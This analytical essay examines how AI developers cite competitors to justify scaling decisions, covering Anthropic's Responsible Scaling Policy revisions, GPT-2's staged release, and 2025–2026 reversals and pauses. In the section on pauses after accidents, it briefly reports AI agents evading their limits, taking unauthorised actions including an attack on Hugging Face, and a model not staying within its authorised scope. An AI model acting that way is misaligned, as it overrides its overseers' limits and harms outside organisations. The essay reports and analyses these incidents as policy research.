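Anthropic has promised to disclose when the replaceability argument influences a decision. If it determines that the absolute level of risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its low marginal risk, it must explain in its Risk Report how the comparison with competitors affected its assessment. The report must also include the comparison itself and an account of Anthropic's lobbying. If marginal risk plays "a major role", the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the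 Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and inform the board and the LTBT only afterwards.

Anthropic has promised to inform more people than METR's template called for, but to admit less. Its reports are public, apart from redactions, whereas the template named only employees, the board and the authorities. But the template called for a company to state that its scaling was no longer safe, and to have tried everything else first. Anthropic only has to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, and it can meet the lobbying requirement by describing whatever steps it took.

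The arrangement also relies on the company to recognise its own reasoning. An executive who privately thinks "OpenAI will do this in March anyway" can write a report that cites only benefits and safeguards. The company would then disclose nothing, and no outsider could show that it should have. The LTBT's approval is the more useful protection here, because its members see the report and can ask what else lay behind the decision, though they too get the report from the people who made that decision.

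Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if any model needed more than ASL-2 protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer lists this promise among its governance commitments.

### Four revisions in under five months

Anthropic revised version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between April and July 2026. After readers pointed out unclear wording, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, a freedom it already had. By version 3.4, Anthropic had written that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover. This commits the company to thinking about a pause, and outsiders can't observe whether it does.

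On the same day as version 3.1, the company reported that it had met its five-week-old goal of launching "moonshot" security projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones. In version 3.2, it gave the LTBT power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, it redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The changes to the definition of "highly capable" matter most for the promises to delay, because both promises depend on it. In version 3.0, a model qualified if Anthropic determined that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In version 2.2, the company had estimated that pace at roughly 35-fold a year in effective compute. Two years of progress at that pace would be 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that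 it meant a doubling of the pace of AI progress, not just of researchers' productivity.

By version 3.4, a model could qualify in either of two ways. It could be capable of replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or AI progress could reach twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The second way also requires that automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and that progress is likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

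Anthropic also decided that the second test would not be met if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose the industry used to advance ninefold a year, and would now advance only threefold without AI tools but still advances ninefold with them. The tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world that lacked them, because two years of threefold progress make ninefold. But progress is no faster than it used to be, so the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of a runaway process, and in this example progress might well continue at the same pace.

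That definition of a runaway process is defensible, but it makes the trigger very hard for outsiders to check. They would have to know how fast AI would be improving without AI tools, and how much of the speedup came from automated research. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Both promises to delay depend on automated research, so a model can be extremely dangerous in some other way without triggering either. Anthropic has a separate threshold for a model that could replace one of the world's few leading specialists in designing a weapon that might kill as many people as COVID-19. For such a model, it commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and to advising policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. It recommends much stronger security for the whole industry, but does not promise to meet that standard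 alone. If Anthropic built this model while two years ahead of everyone else, the policy would not require it to wait, though the company says it would strongly consider doing so.

### OpenAI and the other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published policies of this kind. Long before any of them, OpenAI made a more generous promise. It pledged in its 2018 Charter that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details to be agreed case by case.

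The replaceability argument implies that a company that builds because someone worse otherwise would has no reason to continue once someone better is about to succeed, and the Charter stated that conclusion explicitly. Anthropic promises only to match careful rivals, and would keep competing with them. OpenAI, however, kept the right to decide who counts as value-aligned, and a company that thinks itself the most responsible developer will seldom decide that a competitor qualifies. OpenAI's promise specifies an act and roughly when it would be required, but no outsider could show that this point had been reached.

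The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risk, allowed it to lower its own requirements if it could rigorously confirm that another developer had built or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to acknowledge the change publicly. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

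OpenAI's clause was tighter than Anthropic's existing clause on rivals in two ways. It applied only after a rival had acted, so two companies with such a clause could not release each other from their commitments just by predicting what the other would do. It also required OpenAI's safeguards to be better than the rival's, although almost any protection would have met that standard if the rival had none. In that case, the main constraint would have had to be the requirement not to increase the overall risk, and OpenAI itself judged whether it met that requirement.

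In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Outsiders can hold it to very little on those terms, since some developer will always have done less. Meta's framework of the same year said the company would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this commitment depend on rivals too, because a model no longer uniquely enables an attack once a competitor's model also enables it.

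xAI set a number. In August 2025 it said it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. A limit of that kind doesn't move when a rival releases something worse, and an outside tester could try to reproduce it. The test is only as good as the queries, though, and xAI chose them. Even so, its promise was easier to check on this narrow point than most of those made by safety-focused labs.

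### The promises side by side

A promise constrains a company if it specifies an act and the circumstances in which that act would be wrong, and if outsiders can tell whether those circumstances hold. The table applies these conditions to Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises.

| Promise | Conduct ruled out | Trigger | Who judges | What the company must disclose | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
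| Anthropic, version 1.0: pause | Training past a safety level before the safeguards are ready | Results of the tests for the next level | Anthropic | Test results after release, where possible | Partly: it listed the autonomy tasks but ran the tests itself |
| Anthropic, version 1.0: emergency | Loosening the rules for any lesser reason to do with a rival | A bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic, after consulting governments | The case for loosening them, as far as possible | Governments perhaps could |
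| Anthropic, version 2.2: rivals | Lowering safeguards while rivals have equivalent ones | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without them | Anthropic's board | The change, and the overall risk from AI | Sometimes, once the rival's model is public |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: lead | Going ahead without a strong safety argument | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | Whether it believes it has crossed the threshold | No |
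| Anthropic, version 3.4: careful rivals | Having weaker protection than those rivals | Strong evidence that all of them can show the risk is contained | Anthropic | Whether it believes it has crossed the threshold | Partly, if the rivals publish their evidence |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: marginal risk | Relying heavily on rivals' conduct without the consent of the board and the LTBT | Industry-wide risk is high and marginal risk plays a major role | Anthropic | The comparison with rivals, its effect on the decision, and lobbying | Only if the company admits it |
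| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Competing with a better project | A safety-conscious project is close to AGI | OpenAI | Nothing specified | No |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | Lowering safeguards to a rival's level or below | A rival has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | The change, and evidence that its safeguards are still better | Partly |

All eight name an act and some circumstances, though words such as "significant", "soon" and "safety-conscious" leave the company plenty of room for interpretation. They fail the third condition or only partly meet it. In every row the company decides whether the trigger has been met, and in most rows the trigger depends on another developer's unreleased models. Anthropic's first promise to pause does best because it depended on the company's own models, which an outside body could have tested if Anthropic had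 allowed it.

A company could write a better trigger for its duty to delay and still keep its flexibility about rivals. Anthropic might say that it has a significant lead whenever no other developer has publicly matched its best released model on named tests for three months. This measure would sometimes be wrong because rivals have secret models, and Anthropic could be required to publish its reasons when it thought the measure was wrong. But everyone would know when the duty applied and when Anthropic was claiming an exception.

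### What holds whatever rivals do

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause training applied whatever its competitors did, except in an emergency. Version 3.4 of its policy doesn't oblige it to stop training a model on those terms. Anthropic does promise unconditionally to keep its ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones, on models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, limits on who may bypass them, and controls against theft. It also promises unconditionally to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, and not use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

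Some of these pass the test easily. Anyone can see whether a Risk Report is late, and an employee can see whether a contract contains a gagging clause. Outsiders can partly check the protections against misuse by trying to get round them. Anthropic would still be bound by all of these duties if a rival abandoned its own safeguards. They are worth having, and they rule out some tempting moves, such as quietly weakening the filters to win customers from a less scrupulous competitor. But a company could fulfil all of them while building models as fast as it could.

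Anthropic can drop even its unconditional promises by changing the policy. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the LTBT, which has no veto. Version 2.2 required the company to publish a new policy before it took effect, but since version 3.0 the company may publish it on the day it takes effect. Three months' notice of any change that weakens a promise would put little burden on Anthropic in ordinary times, and would give employees, customers and legislators a chance to object while the old promise still applied.

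## Decisions to go ahead that were defended by competition, 2019 to 2026

When a company can rewrite its own rules, its actions are better evidence than its promises. Since 2019, AI companies have several times gone ahead with something they had held back from or promised not to do, and cited competitors as a reason. They have made three different claims about competition, which are easy to confuse.

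Sometimes a company defends going ahead by saying that a rival already has the same thing. If both products are public, anyone can check this at once by running them on the same tests. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for first releasing Claude, though nobody outside the company could check it. Other times a company says that a rival will soon have the same thing, which takes months to check. A company may also say that it needs money or standing now to have influence later. Outsiders can see whether it got the money, but they can't see what would have happened without it.

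### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a post co-written by Dario Amodei. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so in February it published only a much smaller version.

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, it knew that others could copy it. It argued that withholding the model still "limits the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this" and gave researchers time to discuss the dangers. It did not estimate how much time, or say what would persuade it to release the full model. In May it released a medium-sized version, partly because it thought many developers could already train one as good. It listed seven factors it had considered, including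 how likely others were to copy the model and when, but did not say how much each counted.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, made the first public challenge in June, when he announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's history based partly on interviews, reports that Leahy had worked for about 200 hours with some $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google gave him free. OpenAI's staff told him more about the dangers but did not convince him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him to keep the model private, arguing that GPT-2 mattered less than making it normal for researchers to delay a release when they were worried about safety. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* notes that Leahy's model turned out to be weaker than even the small version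 OpenAI had already published. Until a test showed this, people could have claimed in good faith that an undergraduate already had GPT-2.

On 20 August, OpenAI released a third version, about half the size of the full model. It reported in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet published a full-sized model. Two days later, two master's students at Brown University published one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2* and said that neither student had worked on language models before. According to Shevlane, their model predicted text slightly less well than the full GPT-2 but better than the version OpenAI had just released. Outsiders therefore took 27 weeks from the first announcement to publish a near equivalent.

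After that, each release made the next one easier to defend. The Brown students said their work was not unique and that many others could do the same. In September, Grover's developers released the largest version of their model, which was similar to GPT-2 and designed for studying fake news. They had withheld that version, but said several other large models were now public. Salesforce released a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that month but gave different reasons. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

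OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* played down the competition. The company said it had kept to its original plan of releasing the model in stages, even though larger models had appeared since August. But it had not mentioned such a plan in February, and first described one in May. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) gave copying more weight in the accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They wrote that secrecy no longer worked because "motivated actors can still replicate results". An OpenAI employee also admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

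OpenAI gave two further reasons. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version it had released in August, scoring it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. Compared with the medium version, which had scored 6.07, the increase was more than four times as large. A company that releases models in stages can make every step look small by comparing each model only with the one before it, even if it has no competitor.

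### What the copies proved

By November, anyone could download the Brown students' model and confirm that the public already had something close to GPT-2. The model had been available for more than ten weeks, so OpenAI's release probably added little risk. The claim that a similar model was already public is among the best supported that AI companies have made about rivals.

The copies are much weaker evidence that somebody would have built GPT-2 if OpenAI hadn't. Leahy said the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need", and that withholding the model had given it a mystique, which made copying it more attractive. The Brown students adapted the code for Grover, itself a GPT-2-style model. Both projects depended on free computing from Google, and one of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane that GPT-2 was good marketing for Google's chips. Nvidia, which sold competing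 chips, published its own code for training such models. Outsiders could therefore repeat within about six months what OpenAI had shown them how to do, with a hardware company supplying the computing, but that is little evidence of how long the world would have waited for a first GPT-2.

OpenAI had the most reason of any company to know how close its rivals were, but it couldn't say either, even though the model was cheap by later standards and many of those copying it were willing to talk. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that, before the announcement, they had been unsure whether and how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems. Afterwards they were "largely unable" to find out how far attempts to copy the model had got.

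The replaceability argument also requires the replacement to be at least as harmful. In some ways the copiers were less careful. The Grover team, for example, gave its largest model to researchers who asked by email, after looking up their names on Google. But the copiers thought OpenAI was doing the harm. Vanya Cohen, the other Brown student, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Little misuse of any of these models came to light, so the episode did not show whose approach was worse.

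A company can also make the claim come true by accident, because once its model leaks, it can truthfully say that holding the model back would achieve nothing. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the model itself, and the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### A company to compete with Google

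In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI stopped relying on donations. It had been a non-profit, and now set up a company under the non-profit's control. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to the non-profit. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and had decided to grow much faster than planned. It named no competitor and referred to rivalry only when it offered to merge with an organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

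The founders had been franker in private. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which exists largely because Musk later sued. By OpenAI's account, the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. Musk then left, saying that Google and its laboratory DeepMind needed a serious competitor and that he would build one himself. In December 2018, he told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to OpenAI's timeline of the dispute. OpenAI chose which of these events to publicise while it was fighting Musk in court, but Altman wrote his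 email long before the dispute began.

Outsiders could check the financial part of the case. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a non-profit, far short of billions. Microsoft invested $1 billion within months of OpenAI's change of structure, but Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, reported Altman's view that much more would be necessary.

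The new structure therefore brought in money, as OpenAI said it would. Whether that money made the world safer depends on a chain of further claims. Suppose there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would have fallen behind without it, a 50% chance that staying in front gave it real influence over other developers, and a 50% chance that its influence made the outcome safer. Then there was only a one-in-eight chance that the money helped in the way the founders hoped. These figures are invented, and outsiders have no good way to estimate the real ones.

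People who had helped to build OpenAI went on to found Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023. By creating a competitor to Google, OpenAI's founders may have led to more companies competing, though other companies might have entered anyway.

### Acting before a rival could

OpenAI's next large model is a harder case, because the argument for building it was a forecast. The journalist Karen Hao reports in a book about the company that Amodei wanted to lengthen OpenAI's lead by scaling up GPT-2 as fast as possible without releasing the result immediately. Some of his colleagues favoured growing more gradually. Hao's account of this internal debate is second-hand.

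How long large companies took to respond is a better test of this decision than copying, which had tested the release of GPT-2. The new model, GPT-3, needed far more computing power, and students with free credits could no longer keep up. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design that all these models depend on. Yet by Hao's account, Google's leaders did not act on an internal proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. That was more than two years after OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to developers. Google then declared a "code red" and merged its two AI laboratories.

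DeepMind had moved earlier, partly because of OpenAI. A researcher who joined from OpenAI in 2019 brought a memo arguing for larger language models, and GPT-3 then led DeepMind to spend more on them. If Hao is right, OpenAI had more time than a company afraid of being overtaken would have assumed, and lost some of it by showing its rivals what to do.

This doesn't prove that Google would have stayed slow if OpenAI had waited, since someone else might have alarmed Google by building a large model. But OpenAI could at least have written down in 2019 when it expected a competitor to match a model of GPT-3's size. If no competitor had done so by that date, even with GPT-3 to learn from, the forecast would have been too pessimistic.

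### Three reversals in 2025

By 2025, companies were citing competition to explain why they were abandoning limits they had set themselves. In February, Google dropped a 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. When Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika presented the company's new principles, they described a global competition for AI leadership and said they believed democracies should lead. Nobody could test this claim about who should lead, because they didn't say what an undemocratic country would gain if Google kept its promise.

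Google could have made the more specific claim that OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses a year earlier, which anyone could check in OpenAI's policy. But a competitor willing to do military work would also have made Google's participation less necessary. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it had three suppliers besides Google. If others would do the work anyway, a company does less harm by joining them, but also less good.

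In May 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would give up its cap on investors' returns. In a letter quoted in *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, he wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", and argued that there were now many. That was true, but it doesn't explain why the cap had to go. When a company has many competitors, its investors' returns are less likely to reach the cap, so keeping it should cost them less.

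A better explanation is that investors prefer ordinary shares and could buy them elsewhere. OpenAI had also reportedly given some investors the right to reclaim $26.6 billion if it failed to remove the non-profit's control by certain dates. If investors' demands were the real reason, Altman was using a publicly verifiable fact about rivals to support a claim about OpenAI's need for money that hardly anyone could check. When OpenAI introduced the cap in 2019, it warned that it might change the structure "as the world changes", but it didn't say which changes would justify doing so.

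In July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a memo, which soon leaked, that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it, but he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without the money. In September, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round in which Anthropic raised $13 billion.

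Anthropic stayed at the frontier, but that doesn't show that it needed Qatar's share. The company could have made the claim easier to judge by stating how much it had to raise by a certain date and how much other investors had refused to provide. Readers could then have compared the shortfall with what the Gulf investors put in. That comparison still wouldn't have tested Anthropic's reason for wanting the money.

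In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It based this decision partly on a forecast about its rivals, which it could have tested only by pausing.

### What a list like this leaves out

The companies went ahead in all of these cases, so the cases can't show how often companies reject the argument from competition. Suppose one company considers the argument in ten decisions and accepts it in eight, while another considers it in eighty and also accepts it in eight. The first accepts it 80% of the time and the second only 10%. A critic who collects only the decisions to go ahead would find eight examples from each, and might conclude that the two companies are equally easy to persuade.

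The list also covers only cases in which someone stated the argument and the statement became public. OpenAI's early emails came out through a lawsuit, and Amodei's memo through a leak. The list therefore omits any company that went ahead because of a rival but talked only about helping its customers, and it may include companies that would have gone ahead anyway and mentioned rivals as a respectable excuse.

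Several companies declined to use the argument during the GPT-2 episode. Hugging Face trained a similar model but said it would not release a bigger one until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of fake news but followed its lead anyway. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the model. All three could have defended a release by saying that OpenAI already had such a model and that others were copying it.

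Not all of these companies held back out of concern for safety. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that releasing a large model would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed, and that the company expected OpenAI to release its own soon. An OpenAI employee thought Nvidia was avoiding bad publicity. None of the companies gave up much by waiting a few months, either. But they show that developers who are able to go ahead, and have a ready excuse for doing so, sometimes choose not to.

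Decisions to withhold a model are easier to miss than releases, because a company need not tell anyone that the model exists. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook had quietly declined to release models because of the risks, and he could not interview the researchers who had built them.

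## Decisions to hold back while rivals could go ahead

Anthropic and OpenAI have also held back, mostly in 2026, when they could have pointed to competitors and carried on. These decisions would be hard to explain if the labs used the argument from competition to excuse everything, as its critics fear. Some of the decisions are stronger evidence than others, because stopping after something has gone wrong takes less restraint than stopping while everything seems to be working and customers are waiting.

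### Two models kept off the market

Anthropic had kept its first Claude model for safety research since spring 2022 instead of releasing it. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT (*ChatGPT Turns 4*, The Free Press Journal, 2026). A rival had done what Anthropic declined to do, as the replaceability argument predicts.

The wait may still have done some good. If Claude had alarmed Google's leaders in the summer of 2022, as ChatGPT later did, the race might have begun several months earlier. Nobody can know whether a chatbot from a little-known company would have had that effect. The delay is also weak evidence that Anthropic will give up a lot for safety, because nobody knew in 2022 how valuable launching first would be.

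Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models from February to June 2026 while it improved their safeguards. Amodei thought this probably used up a good part of the company's lead. That is his own estimate, and a company that delays a release can still use the model in its own work. Even so, four months is a long time for a company to keep its best product from most customers because of harm it predicted but had not seen. The promises to delay in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concern automated research, so they did not require this wait.

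### Refusing the Department of War

In its 2026 dispute with the US Department of War, Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of its models. It could easily have argued that refusing would change nothing, because the department had awarded similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI the year before. If any of the three was willing to allow those uses, Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of the work but did not prevent it. Williams's chemist George would have been in the same position if he had turned down the job.

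The refusal had some commercial benefit. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* cites an Axios report that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days that followed. Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused, so the rise is weak evidence of its motives.

### Pauses after accidents

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents at both companies got past their limits and took unauthorised actions, some against other organisations' systems. Both companies responded by stopping some of their training.

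Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) describes the company's pause of several weeks in riskier reinforcement learning. OpenAI had been slowing down at about the same time, so neither company lost much ground to the other.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it acted because of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework.

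Of the three, this pause comes closest to keeping a promise, because OpenAI had published that threshold beforehand. But the accident had already happened, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused because of the threshold alone. The pause can't have delayed the product for long, since OpenAI launched Astra in early September.

OpenAI's second pause was shorter but covered more. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped running them internally, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It spent the time repairing weaknesses and restricting the models' access to the internet. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) added that METR and Redwood Research,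 another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI later said that the September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, The Free Press Journal reports. Karnofsky gave the same uncertainty as a reason not to make promises that depend on how careful rivals are, but OpenAI paused despite it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause. If OpenAI had a three-month lead, an 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of it.

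OpenAI may have given up less than usual by pausing. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had left the company short of computing power, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training might free some of its computers to serve customers. That doesn't show that OpenAI paused for this reason.

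In all three cases the company could have carried on by arguing that its rivals were still training. Its decision to stop is therefore some evidence against the universal-excuse charge. But stopping after something has gone wrong doesn't show that the company would stop to prevent it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company was about to release it. OpenAI dropped the model on the eve of its September developer conference after it did worse than its predecessor in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Reuters, citing the same report, said OpenAI had planned a public release in October and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

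Competitors kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last one leads an index of coding agents. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI could still sell the original Astra, so holding back meant giving up an improvement to its best product but not its place in the market.

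The decision is harder to interpret because it came about a week after the September incident, when another accident would have been especially embarrassing. The tests were internal, and the public knows about them mainly through a newspaper. If OpenAI had announced in advance which result would stop a release, as xAI did when it set a limit of one restricted query in twenty, outsiders could tell whether the company was following a rule or reacting to the incident.

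### What Amodei would do alone

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly, both because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

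He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work now, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't cause one. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the part of the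 plan that could put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage depended on other companies.

This was close to what Anthropic had said in June. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that if a single lab paused, another would take the lead without the wider deliberation that was needed. A credible slowdown would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would never agree.

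The prospects for a joint slowdown soon looked poor. Trump rejected it, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Within weeks, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development, NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, had already told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

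By November, Anthropic had unilaterally paused general releases and delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the delay.

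Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wanted Congress to impose on every developer. Häggström imagines that once AI starts improving itself, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Over six generations, Anthropic's rule would add 12 weeks of waiting, and the law Amodei wants would add about 12 to 18 months. The difference gives a rough idea of how much less Anthropic thinks it can hold back when its rivals don't have to.

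OpenAI also wants limits that apply to everyone. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a level of ability that none would exceed until they can monitor their models better, Exame reports. He suggested perplexity as one measure, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code and GPT-4 scored 0.91. Pachocki thought that new abilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not propose that range as the limit. Such a threshold could make a promise to stop much more precise, but companies would first have to test their models on the same data. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing its score.

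In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Like Amodei's promise to stop if he came to think AI could not be built safely, this commitment would not allow competition as an excuse for going ahead, but it leaves the company to judge when it applies. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, they also argued that common standards are essential to avoid putting cautious developers at a disadvantage.

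### Who gains from a slowdown

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks the call for a slowdown is sincere but also good for business. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) argues that models have improved so quickly that they have created several problems for the companies that make them, which slower progress would ease. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

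If convenience explained the pauses, companies would delay work that brings in no money yet and release whatever they could sell. Tech Trenches sees this pattern in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic postponed a training run but released new products before its stock market listing on 19 November. Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra don't fit the pattern, because the companies held back models they could have sold. Anthropic's November pause on general releases doesn't fit either, although the latest models were already on sale by then.

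Heath had predicted in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that investors would react strongly if a listed company paused its training. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the delay, 11 days after the company raised $81.3 billion in its listing, according to The Straits Times. That rise is hard to interpret, because MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy them. Investors may also have already known about the delay, because Anthropic said in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had recently delayed training a new model for more than a month. It also warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

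The prospectus also makes the delay more believable. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or can see when training starts, but the company would risk legal trouble if it lied to investors. For that reason, even the sceptical Tech Trenches post accepts that Anthropic moved something.

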